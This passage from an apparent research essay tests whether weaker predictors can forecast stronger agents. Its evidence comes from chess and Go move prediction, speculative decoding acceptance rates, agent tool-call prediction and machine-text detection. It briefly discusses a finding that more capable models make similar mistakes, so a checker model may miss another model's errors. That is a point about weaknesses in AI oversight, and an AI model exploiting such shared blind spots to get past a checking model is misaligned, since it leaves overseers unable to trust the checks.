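Within the Leela family, agreement with the strongest version falls steadily from 62 percent to 28 percent as the other version gets weaker. From these four rows alone, the agreement rate would seem to be a good measure of the capability gap.

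In the other rows, agreement does not follow strength. Leela 3200 agrees with Stockfish on 47 percent of moves, whether Stockfish looks 15 turns ahead or only one. Leela agrees on 57 percent of moves with a network trained to imitate club players rated 1100. Stockfish at depth 15 is a far better player than that network, so here the kind of player affects agreement more than strength does.

Some of this probably comes from how the programs were built. Maia and Leela share a network design, while the Stockfish of 2020 combined a fast search with rules written by human experts. Like the language models trained on weak players' games, Maia also names the most common choice of many players, so its top guess is likely to be better than a typical move by a player rated 1100.

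Two strong engines can also disagree because a position has several good moves. Under the theory in the previous section, a large gap in ability can coexist with an agreement rate of almost 99 percent. The two programs here are both very strong, yet they disagree on more than half of all moves. Without knowing what kind of players we are comparing, we can't infer the size of a capability gap from an agreement rate, whether high or low.

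### Better predictions of the same players

Programs that predict human chess moves have improved a good deal since 2020. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which takes the ratings of both players and the last eight positions as input. On 884,049 positions from Lichess games, Maia-3 matched 57.1 percent of the players' moves, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2, 51.6 percent for the original Maia and 53.7 percent for GPT-3.5, a general language model. Because the programs were scored on the same positions, the differences in match rate are due to the programs and not the players.

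Average surprise fell too. Tang and colleagues report a *perplexity* of 4.07 for Maia-2, down from 4.67 for the original Maia. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits, or the number of equally likely moves that would produce the same average surprise. The paper gives these figures in "bits", but perplexity is a number of choices. Converted to bits, the average surprise fell from 2.22 to 2.03 per move.

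Much of the recent improvement comes from giving models more information rather than making them better at chess. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) trained three versions of a network and tested them on 1.1 million positions. The version given only the board and the players' ratings matched 47.6 percent of moves. Adding the previous 20 moves raised this to 52.9 percent, and adding the time control and the clock raised it to 55.2 percent. The gains were nearly the same at every level of play.

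Predictions also improve when they are tailored to the individual player. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), Tang and Jiao's group adapted a predictor to particular people using only 20 games each, which raised its accuracy from 51.4 to 53.2 percent. Earlier methods needed about 5,000 games per person for a similar gain.

A good measure of the capability gap should not change when only the predictor's information changes, but in chess the agreement rate and cross-entropy both change substantially. Giving Otter the recent moves and the clock changed its accuracy by 7.6 points, more than the difference in accuracy between predicting players rated 1100–1199 and predicting those rated 1900–1999.

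### Stronger people can be easier to predict

The chess results also contain a pattern that runs against a simple reading of Vinge. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested Maia-2 and the largest version of Maia-3 on the same moves from rapid games, which give each player roughly 8 to 15 minutes, and sorted the results by the player's rating:

| Player's rating | Maia-2 accuracy (%) | Maia-3 accuracy (%) |
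|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8 | 58.8 |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Above 2800 | 48.5 | 58.0 |

Maia-3's accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for players close to world-class than for beginners. It dropped for players rated above 2800 but was still higher than for average players. Otter's accuracy also rose with rating, from 49.5 percent for players below 1100 to 57.4 percent for those from 1900 to 1999, then dipped slightly to 56.8 percent for everyone above that. Its test set had 100,000 positions from each rating group, so the rise isn't due to some groups having more test data than others.

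Mistakes explain much of this. A position may have one good move and many bad ones, so a player who errs has more ways to surprise the predictor. The player in the earlier example, who finds the best move 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among eight bad ones, gives even a perfect predictor an average of 2.17 bits of surprise. If the player finds the best move 90 percent of the time, the average falls to 0.77 bits. The better player is more predictable because the predictor only needs to know which move is good.

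The recorded games fit this account. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that both Maia and Leela tended to match good moves more often than bad ones. Tarun Kumar S notes that Otter predicts too few blunders, since it favours sensible moves and any particular blunder is rare. It is easier to predict that a player will blunder than to predict which blunder they will make. In a separate test, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a player's next move would lower their winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, it was right 71.7 percent of the time when given the players' ratings and the state of the clock.

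The programs were also more accurate when the best move was much better than the second best, often because it was something obvious that almost everyone finds, such as taking back a piece. When the only good move is hard to see, a strong player should be more predictable than a weak one, provided that the predictor can see the move too. Players at different levels also reach different kinds of positions. The researchers took each group's moves from its own games, so some of the rise in accuracy may come from the positions and not from the players.

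The drop above 2800 seems to come from how the predictor was trained. Maia-3's training gave equal weight to each band of 100 rating points up to 2600, but put everyone above 2600 into one last band, so it had no more examples from all of these players together than from those rated between, say, 1500 and 1600. When Carlson raised the ratings given to Maia-3 as far as 3200 for one middlegame position, the probability of its top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change with little basis in its training data.

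Carlson's Matilda uses the Stockfish engine to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely, then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities with a small network. It can also account for the individual player's style. For players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 61.1 to 68.4 percent and cut the average surprise from about 1.68 bits per move to 1.30. For those rated 2500 to 2600, accuracy hardly changed, from 62.4 to 62.5 percent. Of all the groups above 2500, players above 3000 were the easiest for Matilda to predict.

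Extra training games don't account for the improvement over Maia-3. Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with the engine's evaluations and one without, and the version without them barely improved on Maia-3. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player chose the engine's top move instead. When the player didn't choose the engine's top move, the evaluations made the forecasts slightly worse.

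This is an example of surprise caused by limited computation. Maia-3 could recognise moves that looked natural to strong players but could not calculate whether they worked. The strongest players were hard to predict partly because they calculated things that Stockfish could calculate but Maia-3 could not. Arbital's version of Vinge's argument applies only to predictors without machine aid, and that condition matters in practice.

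Carlson removed accounts that belonged to chess programs or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts supplied 59 to 77 percent of the raw data between ratings of 2900 and 3000, and a larger share above 3000. The remaining sample above 3000 came from only 105 people.

The relationship between skill and predictability is less clear in Go. Carlson used a network trained on human Go games to predict the moves of four groups of players. It matched 52.3 percent of moves by amateurs ranked 5 or 6 dan, 53.5 percent by stronger amateurs ranked 7 dan and above, 52.1 percent by professionals in 2014–15 and 55.5 percent by professionals in 2025. Professionals are stronger than the amateurs, but only the 2025 group was easier to predict. The agreement rate doesn't reliably rise or fall with skill.

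### Move 37

The most famous surprising move in any game between a person and a machine is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's own account of the project, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. AlphaGo had learned from human games how experts play, and this was its estimate of the probability that a human would choose the move. The surprisal is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

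Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win it, also had a chance of 1 in 10,000. It therefore has the same surprisal as AlphaGo's move, 13.3 bits, even though Lee lost the match 4–1, so this figure does not measure how far ahead AlphaGo was. The match score is a better measure of the gap and would correspond to a rating lead of about 240 points, though that estimate is based on only five games.

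A chance of 1 in 10,000 also sounds rarer than it is. A Go board has 361 points, so a forecast spreads some probability over many unlikely moves. If 250 moves each had a 1 in 10,000 chance on every turn, their combined probability would be 2.5 percent per turn. Over 100 turns, a player who behaved exactly as forecast would have a 92 percent chance of making at least one of them. The real forecasts may have given such moves less probability, but commentators picked out move 37 after it was played because it was extraordinary. Measuring how unpredictable AlphaGo was would require the average surprisal of all its moves, including the routine ones.

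Move 37 shows that AlphaGo could choose a strong move that its own model of human play had nearly ruled out. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. That reading depends on the move being good, which people could not have inferred from its surprisal alone. They learned it from the game and from later analysis.

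People can learn such knowledge from the machine. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. Over that period, the players' moves matched the program's increasingly often, and the rise became much steeper after 2017, when a program of this kind became publicly available. A predictor trained on newer games might therefore give AlphaGo's moves higher probabilities, and so fewer bits of surprise.

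### Novel moves after AlphaGo

If machines had introduced good moves that people found surprising, human play might become more surprising as people learned from them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for this effect in professional Go. They judged the quality of 5.8 million human decisions by using a superhuman program to simulate 10,000 continuations after each one. They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced something never recorded before. According to Scientific American, they looked at up to the first 60 moves, and a game whose first new move came at move 9 counted as more novel than one whose first new move came at move 15.

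After superhuman programs arrived, human players made better decisions and played novel moves more often. Novelty had been a poor sign of skill, but it became associated with higher quality once players could learn from a strong program or check their ideas with it. The same amount of novelty can therefore accompany different levels of ability in different periods.

The study can't show on its own that novelty caused the improvement. Separate evidence makes access to AI the likely cause of better play. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a natural experiment in which players with access to an open-source Go program improved significantly, while Korean Army players without access did not. But players with access could have improved by copying the program's moves as well as by trying new ones of their own.

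Novelty depends on the record, as surprisal depends on the predictor. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that some recent changes in Go openings look less "alien" against a longer history of the game. The choice of record can also reverse the trend. Compared with everything played before, Go became more novel after AlphaGo. Yet Carlson's predictor, which adjusts its forecasts to the period, matched 55.5 percent of professional moves in 2025, up from 52.1 percent in 2014–15. The samples contain different players, so the comparison isn't exact. Both trends can occur together if many professionals adopt the same new ideas. Their moves will then be quite predictable to someone who knows the new games, even though they are unfamiliar to someone who knows only the old ones.

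### Weighting disagreement by its cost

Agreement rates count any move other than the engine's choice as a disagreement, whether it is equally good or a blunder that loses a queen. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), a study of chess, notes that researchers can also record how much worse the player's move was than the engine's best move. Engines usually express this difference in *centipawns*, or hundredths of the value of a pawn.

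Two hypothetical players, Ana and Ben, each make 100 moves from roughly equal positions and agree with the engine on 60. Ana's other 40 moves lose 10 centipawns each. Of Ben's other 40, 36 lose 10 centipawns each and four lose 300 each, about the value of a knight. Their agreement rates are identical, but Ana loses an average of 4 centipawns per move and Ben loses 15.6.

Centipawns have a weakness of their own, which *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out: losing a given number of them matters much less in a winning position than in an equal one. Lichess deals with this by converting the engine's evaluation c into an estimated chance of winning. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

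Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c)).

Losing 300 centipawns from an equal position lowers a player's winning chances from 50 percent to about 25 percent. The same loss from a 1,000-centipawn lead lowers them only from 97.5 percent to 92.9 percent. In the example, Ana loses an average of 0.37 percentage points of winning chances per move and Ben loses 1.34. Ben's average would have been 0.52 if all four large errors had come at a 1,000-centipawn lead.

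Kenneth Regan, whose statistical methods the international chess federation uses to detect cheating, developed a more elaborate version, which *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) explains. For each position, Regan's model uses the differences in value between the leading moves to estimate the probability r that a player of a given skill would choose the engine's top-ranked move. Two numbers, sensitivity and consistency, describe the player's skill and are calibrated on millions of recorded games. The expected number of matches is the sum of r over all the positions, and the variance is the sum of r(1 − r).

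If a player faces 100 positions in which r is 0.5, the expected number of matches with the engine is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A player who matches 70 times is 4 standard deviations above expectation, which is about the threshold at which the system flags a player. Someone who matches 70 times in positions where nearly every move is forced would not stand out. The system applies a similar test to the total size of the player's errors. It also computes an *Intrinsic Performance Rating*, which estimates playing strength on the Elo scale from the quality of the moves rather than from who won.

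Regan's method compares a player with an engine, but the same idea can apply to a predictor and an acting agent. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, an engine can evaluate both moves, and the cost of the disagreement is

cost = Win% after the agent's move − Win% after the predictor's guess.

This approximates letting an imitation agent play one turn and then finishing the game, but takes less computation. The difference in value is zero when the two moves are equally good, positive if Deep Blue plays an unexpected winning sacrifice, and negative if RandomBlue gives away a knight. Averaged over many moves, this difference would show which player tends to choose better moves, which the agreement rate cannot show.

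It does this by measuring the quality of the moves, which limits what a researcher could conclude from it. Ratings calculated from the same evaluations would necessarily rise as the predictor's errors became more serious. A fair test would need ratings based on game results, and would have to check whether the predictor's serious errors provide any information beyond those ratings.

The method also needs a judge that can recognise the better move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses a superhuman Go program to measure the gap in quality between the program's decisions and people's, and argues that a program no better than the players could not detect their improvement. A weaker judge might mistake a move as good as move 37 for an error. Chess engines are strong enough to judge any human player, but when the acting agent is itself the strongest engine available,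 researchers have to judge its moves by running the same engine for longer or by waiting for the result of the game.

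## Language models predicting language models

Researchers can seldom compute excess surprise, because they rarely know how likely an agent was to act as it did. The record of a chess game, for example, shows which moves a player chose but not how likely the player was to choose them. A language model, however, calculates a probability for every possible next token at each step, and anyone running the model can read those probabilities. If a second model calculates its own probabilities for the same text, researchers can compare its forecast with the first model's true distribution at millions of points. Engineers already make this comparison routinely to run large models faster.

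### Speculative decoding

A large language model is slow partly because it writes one token at a time and must run in full for each. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) describes the standard remedy, *speculative decoding*. A small, fast *draft model* predicts the next few tokens, and the large *target model* checks them all in a single run. Here, the draft model is the predictor and the target model is the acting agent.

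The check leaves the target's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the draft proposes a token to which it gave probability q and the target gives probability p. The algorithm keeps the token if p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target gives a higher probability than the draft did, in proportion to the difference.

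Here is an example with only three possible words:

| Next word | Target's probability p | Draft's probability q | Chance of keeping the word if drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The draft model proposes "tea" 40 percent of the time, and the algorithm always accepts it. The draft model proposes "coffee" 40 percent of the time and "water" 20 percent. The algorithm accepts three quarters of the "coffee" proposals and half of the "water" proposals, which adds 30 and 10 percent, so the total acceptance rate is 80 percent. In the other 20 percent of cases, the replacement is always "tea", the only word to which the draft model gives a lower probability than the target model does. This raises "tea" to 60 percent, so all three words appear exactly as often as they would if the target model generated the text alone.

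Each word adds the smaller of p and q to the acceptance rate. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the difference between them, and both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so

acceptance rate = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|.

The amount subtracted is the total variation distance, which here is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. Kumar and colleagues credit the result to a 2023 paper by Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues. Sharma (2026) uses the result in *TVP* to design better training for draft models.

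The acceptance rate has some of the properties we want in a measure of unpredictability. It leaves out the agent's own randomness, as excess surprise does, but it can never become infinite. A draft that matches the target's probabilities exactly has every guess accepted, however random the target is. Some systems make the target always write its most probable token. A guess is then accepted only if it is that token, so the acceptance rate equals the agreement rate.

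Acceptance determines how much time the method saves. If each guess has the same chance a of acceptance and the draft proposes five tokens at a time, the target produces an average of (1 − a⁶)/(1 − a) tokens per run, which is 2.4 at 60 percent acceptance and 3.7 at 80 percent. Engineers therefore have a financial reason to measure acceptance for many pairs of models. The predictor is nearly always the weaker model. These measurements are probably the largest body of data on weaker agents predicting stronger ones, though nobody collected them to test Vinge's argument.

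Unlike an imitation agent, the draft model receives the correct token after each mistake and continues from there, so its errors don't compound. At 92 percent acceptance per token, the chance that 40 guesses in a row would all be accepted is only about 4 percent.

### Larger drafts and larger targets

If unpredictability rose with the capability gap, acceptance would rise as the draft improved and fall as the target improved. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) tested both predictions with 10 drafts and 13 targets, on prompts describing everyday situations, which the models had to continue. The table gives some of the acceptance rates, in percent. OPT is an older family of models from Meta, and Qwen is a family from Alibaba. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

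| Target | OPT 0.125B draft | OPT 2.7B draft | Qwen2.5 0.5B draft | Qwen2.5 3B draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 59.6 | 67.9 | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| OPT 30B | 67.8 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 74.9 |
| OPT 66B | 71.2 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 59.9 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 59.3 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 52.1 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
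| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.0 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 71.4 |

The first half of the prediction holds up well, since the larger draft in each family does better against every target. The second half doesn't. Between the smallest and largest targets, acceptance falls by about 8 points for Qwen1.5, barely changes for Qwen2.5 with the Qwen drafts, and rises by more than 10 points for OPT. An OPT draft with 125 million parameters predicts a model 500 times its size better than it predicts a model 100 times its size.

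Size is an imperfect stand-in for ability, so Bozorgkhoo and Molybog also compared acceptance with each model's perplexity on the same collection of texts, where lower is better. The plane that best fits their results is

acceptance = 0.642 − 0.0067 × draft's perplexity + 0.013 × target's perplexity.

According to this formula, replacing a target of perplexity 15 with a better one of perplexity 10 lowers acceptance by about 6.5 points. The direction fits Vinge's argument. But the formula accounts for only 60 percent of the variation, and the only targets with a perplexity above 12 are the three OPT models, so the effect may come from something peculiar to OPT. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog found no robust trend in acceptance with the target's quality when they held the draft fixed.

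The researchers estimated these rates by counting accepted tokens at nine draft lengths and fitting a single constant rate to each pair, though some tokens are much easier to guess than others. That simplification might shift individual figures slightly, but it seems unlikely to have reversed the trend for one family and not for another.

### Shared training

Two models from the same family usually learned from similar text, so a small one may predict a large one well because they behave similarly. The table allows a rough check. Qwen2.5 3B models this text better than OPT 2.7B, with a perplexity of 12.6 against 17.4. Its acceptance rate is 7 points higher than OPT 2.7B's when the target is Qwen2.5 72B, but only 0.3 points higher when the target is OPT 66B. Some of the 7-point lead must come from resemblance within the family, because a lead due only to being the better model would have shrunk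 less.

In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) compared two draft models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The target was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The first draft model had the same kind of training, and the second was an ordinary Qwen2.5 assistant. Over 500 mathematics problems, the target accepted an average of 3.94 of every 5 tokens from the first and 2.67 from the second. If every token had the same chance of acceptance, these averages would correspond to acceptance rates of about 92 and 80 percent, or total variation distances of 0.08 and 0.20.

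The distance differed by a factor of two and a half between draft models of equal size. Shared habits don't explain all of this difference, because a model trained on mathematical reasoning is probably also better at mathematics. A cleaner experiment would match the two draft models on their mathematics scores as well as their size.

Training can also change acceptance when both models stay the same size. Sharma compared ways of training draft models that read the target's internal signals. When fine-tuning existing drafts, replacing the usual cross-entropy objective with one designed around acceptance increased the average number of accepted tokens by 9.8 percent without making the target less capable. Such a change should not affect a measure of the capability gap, just as giving a chess predictor access to the clock should not.

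Meng's records also show where the rejections happen. The target accepted at least 93 percent of numbers and mathematical operators from either draft. The acceptance probability was only 79 percent for the draft with similar training, and 44 percent for the other, at words such as "wait", "however" and "check", where the target reconsiders. This resembles the chess experiments in which one or two well-timed engine moves made most of the difference, although Meng didn't test whether these words affect the final answer.

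### Converting surprise into changed decisions

Total variation distance, excess surprise and the agreement rate all compare a forecast with an agent's behaviour, but studies often report only one. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured all three on the same text to find out how well one measure predicts another.

Engineers often compress a model by rounding its parameters, deleting some of them or removing whole layers. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 models, using such methods and random noise, and had each copy read the same text as its original. At every token, Felicio recorded the total variation distance and the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, and whether their top choices differed.

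The share of tokens at which a copy's top choice differed from its original's was close to the average total variation distance between them. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average distance of 0.05 from its original will usually have a different top choice at about 5 percent of tokens.

KL divergence is more complicated to convert into a number of changed choices. Doubling a small disturbance to the model roughly doubles both the total variation distance and the number of changed choices, but it quadruples the KL divergence. The number of changed choices therefore grows with the square root of the divergence. Felicio found that this rule worked well for one model on one kind of text, but its constant varied fourfold across models and texts.

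Most of that variation comes from averaging. Suppose two passages have 100 tokens each. In the first, every token has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. In the second, four tokens have 0.25 nats each and the rest have none, so both passages average 0.01. In Felicio's data, the total variation distance at a token is about half the square root of its KL divergence. That is 0.05 at every token of the first passage and 0.25 at four tokens of the second, so we would expect about five changed choices in the first and one in the second. Ordinary prose in the study was more like the first passage, while in the mathematics problems most tokens were nearly certain and a few accounted for almost all the divergence, as in the second.

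Comparing average excess surprise across domains is therefore risky. Felicio compared pairs of copies, drawn from different models and texts, whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10 percent. In 10.8 percent of these pairs, the copy with the lower KL divergence had changed more of its choices. Total variation distance misordered 1.3 percent of them. Within a single model and text, KL divergence misordered only 0.2 percent of pairs. A researcher who finds more excess surprise per token in an agent's mathematics than in its essays can't conclude that the mathematics contains more unexpected decisions.

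The near-equality of total variation and changed choices is an observed pattern that can fail when two words are almost equally likely. Suppose the target gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while the draft gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The total variation distance is only 0.02, yet the top choices differ every time. Felicio's ratio stayed near 1 because near-ties are rare enough, and most disturbances to them small enough, for such cases to balance out. In a later test on computer code, one new model had a median ratio of 0.91.

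Temperature can also affect the two measures differently. Meng raised it from 0.3 to 0.9 for both the draft and target models. The share of drafted tokens that matched the target's top choice fell from 91.7 to 83.6 percent, but the acceptance probability fell only from 92.7 to 91.5 percent. Both models had become more random, but the draft still predicted the target nearly as well.

Felicio's 802 copies are damaged versions of their originals, not independently trained models of unequal ability, so they can't show how total variation changes with a capability gap. But the study also includes 20 pairs in which a smaller model from the same family, sometimes also compressed, predicted a larger one. Estimating these pairs' rate of disagreement from total variation gave an average error of 3.6 percent. The conversion seems to hold for models of different sizes, at least within a family and on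 the mathematics problems Felicio used.

Measuring how far a compressed model departs from the original reveals little about whether its changed choices are worse. Felicio compared two compressed versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence from the original and nearly the same share of changed choices. One scored 33.3 points lower than the original on mathematics problems, and the other scored 4.8 points higher. None of the three measures would have distinguished the version that got worse from the one that improved.

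### Predicting an agent's next action

A token is a very small action. Many tokens complete a word or formula already under way, so high agreement on them is weak evidence that a predictor can foresee what the other model is trying to do. Language models that work as agents also take larger actions, called *tool calls*, such as searching the web or looking up a customer's order. To reduce the wait for results, engineers have begun to predict these calls and run them early.

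*Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors on Qwen3-4B, an agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent answered questions that required several searches, or helped simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The researchers recorded each run, cut the record off just before a tool call, and asked the predictor for that call. A prediction counted as correct only if it had the right tool and exactly the right value for every argument. A search for "Lyon population" would not match a search for "population of Lyon", although the two would probably return the same pages. This rule makes sense for engineers, who can reuse a result only if the call was the same, but like the agreement rate in chess, it counts a different but equally good choice as a miss.

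Averaged over five sets of tasks, the results were:

| Predictor of Qwen3-4B | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B itself | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B itself, after supervised training | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B itself, after reinforcement learning as well | 61.2 |

In the first three rows, the match rate rises as the predictor approaches the agent's size, as we would expect if a smaller capability gap made prediction easier. The match rate also rose in a newer model family, from 13.7 to 22.3 to 33.2 percent.

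But the third row has no capability gap, because the agent was predicting its own calls, and it still failed to predict 71 percent of them. The agent normally reasons before making a call. In the test, a short, fixed passage replaced that reasoning, so the predictor had to name the call immediately. In effect, the agent was predicting a version of itself that had more time to think.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model should therefore be compared with 29.1 percent rather than 100. It was right about 64 percent as often as the agent itself, and the smallest model about 31 percent as often. Most of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's misses would have occurred without any difference in ability, but a reader who saw only its 81 percent miss rate might attribute them to the agent's superior ability. Another useful baseline would be how often the agent makes the same call when run twice from the same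 point with its usual reasoning. That would show how much of the remaining error comes from the agent's own randomness.

The last two rows measure something slightly different. Ji and colleagues trained one model both to do the tasks and to predict its own calls, then compared its predictions with the calls it made after training. The model may therefore have become easier to predict as well as better at predicting. Its match rate more than doubled, while its success rate on the tasks rose only from 26.4 percent to 27.7 percent.

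Training Qwen3-4B on search questions made it more predictable but less capable on the airline tasks. Its match rate rose from 35.6 to 45.6 percent, while its success rate fell from 21.6 to 17.6 percent.

### More guesses, more thinking and more memory

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) reported in *Speculative Actions* that they could predict up to 55 percent of an agent's next actions. That figure comes from chess, where GPT-5 on a low-effort setting predicted the moves of GPT-5 on a high-effort setting, so again a model was predicting itself at a higher effort setting. The predictor had three guesses per move, and one of them was right 54.7 percent of the time. If the first guess was the most likely to be correct, it was right between about 18 and 54.7 percent of the time. The result is therefore not comparable to the roughly 50 percent that chess programs achieve with a single guess at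 a person's move.

In the same study, models predicted between 22 and 38 percent of the tool calls needed to answer a shop's customers, and stronger models were generally more accurate. They had to predict what the customer would say next as well as the calls that would follow, so some of their errors came from mispredicting the customer rather than the agent. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the best match rate was 46 percent, again with three guesses.

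Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, used a weaker model to predict a stronger one's actions. GPT-4.1-mini predicted GPT-5-mini's actions on websites and GPT-5.4's actions in customer service and Wikipedia searches. With one guess per action and no information from earlier tasks, it correctly predicted 12.5 to 20.5 percent of them, depending on the task.

The researchers then gave the predictor records of the agent's past runs and of its own past mistakes, without retraining it. In customer service, its match rate rose from 12.7 to 19.9 percent. Across the four sets of tasks where it predicted actions, the best match rates with memory ranged from 17.4 to 27.5 percent. Both models were as capable as before, and the replayed actions were the same. Memory removed some of the surprise that came from unfamiliarity, so the match rate again fails the second part of the test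 for a measure because it changes when the capability gap doesn't.

### Why machine-written text is less surprising

Research on detecting machine-written text has found that language models predict a good model's text more easily than most human text, so stronger writers are not always harder to predict. GLTR, a detection tool from 2019, coloured each word in a passage by how highly a language model ranked it as the next word. Human writers used more low-ranked words. Seeing the colours raised people's success at recognising machine-written text from 54 to 72 percent.

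That tool dealt with models that were weak by present standards, but the pattern also held for ChatGPT. Binoculars, a detector that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two much smaller models to assess whether a passage is unusually predictable. In their tests, it identified more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's text and misclassified about 1 in 10,000 human texts as machine-written.

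Binoculars accounts for a text's subject, which also affects how surprising the text is to a language model. A story about a capybara that studies astrophysics will contain unlikely words whether a person or a chatbot writes it. The detector therefore divides the passage's surprise by a baseline, which is how surprising one of its two models' predictions are to the other on the same passage. Text by a person tends to be more surprising than this baseline, while text by a machine is closer to it.

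This is strong evidence against using raw cross-entropy as a measure of the capability gap, but weaker evidence against using excess surprise. Cross-entropy also includes the writer's own randomness, or entropy, and language models usually write at settings that favour their most probable words. Suppose a person's writing has an entropy of 3 bits per word and a small model predicting it adds 1 bit of excess surprise, for a total of 4. A strong model's text might have an entropy of only 1 bit and an excess of 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The strong model's text would look more predictable than the person's, even though the small model's forecast was further from the writer's true probabilities. Researchers can calculate the two parts separately for the language model but not for the person, because nobody can read a person's probabilities.

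The argument from entropy does not apply when a model always writes its most probable word. Such a model has no randomness of its own, so all of the small model's surprise is excess. A low total then means that the small model predicted the text well.

Text can also be predictable because something has gone wrong. In Meng's experiment, when the target always chose its most probable token, it ran out of space on 46 of the 500 mathematics problems, mostly because it kept rechecking its own work. All 46 final answers were wrong. Yet the draft's guesses in these long passages had an acceptance rate near 99 percent, higher than in the successful solutions. Interpreting this low surprise as a sign of a small capability gap would not explain why the target failed.

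### Agreement on answers

Agreement has a firmer connection with ability when each action is a complete answer that is either right or wrong. Suppose an agent answers 90 percent of a set of questions correctly, and the best the predictor can do on them is 50 percent. If the predictor could guess the agent's answers 70 percent of the time, it could hand in those guesses as its own. At most 10 percentage points of them would match a wrong answer, so it would score at least 60 percent, which contradicts the assumption. In general,

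agreement rate ≤ 1 − (agent's score − predictor's best score).

Here the agreement rate can't exceed 60 percent. This limit is a quantitative version of Vinge's argument. It is much stricter than the limits for single tokens or chess moves, where two players can agree on nearly everything and still get very different results. Like those limits, it sets only a maximum, so two models that each score 50 percent might agree on every question or on none.

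High agreement is also ambiguous, because two accurate models will agree often simply by being right. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed a correction in a paper titled *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, like the older statistic known as Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

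The expected agreement is how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the real ones but made their mistakes independently. If each model answers 90 percent of four-choice questions correctly, both will be right on 81 percent. Both will be wrong on 1 percent, and on a third of those they will pick the same one of the three wrong options, so the expected agreement is about 81.3 percent. If the real models agree on 87 percent, the adjusted figure is (87 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3), or about 0.30.

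Two models that are each right half the time have an expected agreement of 25 percent plus a third of 25 percent, or 33.3 percent. If they agree on 60 percent of questions, the adjusted figure is 0.40. They agree less often than the accurate pair, but their mistakes have more in common. The published measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, not only their top choices, so it can detect agreement between two models that are both unsure.

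Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models tend to be more alike. This is a concern when one model checks another, because the checker may miss errors it would have made itself. The finding also complicates the hypothesis that better models are harder to predict. If models become more alike as they improve, knowing one may help to predict the next, even where both are wrong. The adjustment removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, so what remains measures similarity and should not be expected to grow or shrink with the capability gap.

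### Whether models predict themselves best

Ji and colleagues found that an agent predicts its own tool calls better than smaller models do, and concluded that the best available predictor of an agent is often the agent itself. But their comparison doesn't show whether the agent has some special access to its own tendencies or does better because it is larger than the other predictors. Testing a different model of equal ability would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

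In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can. They trained one model to answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation, such as what the second character of its reply would be, or whether it would prefer a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour in many situations and asked it the same questions about the first. The first model generally predicted itself more accurately, even when the second was more capable. For example, Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did.

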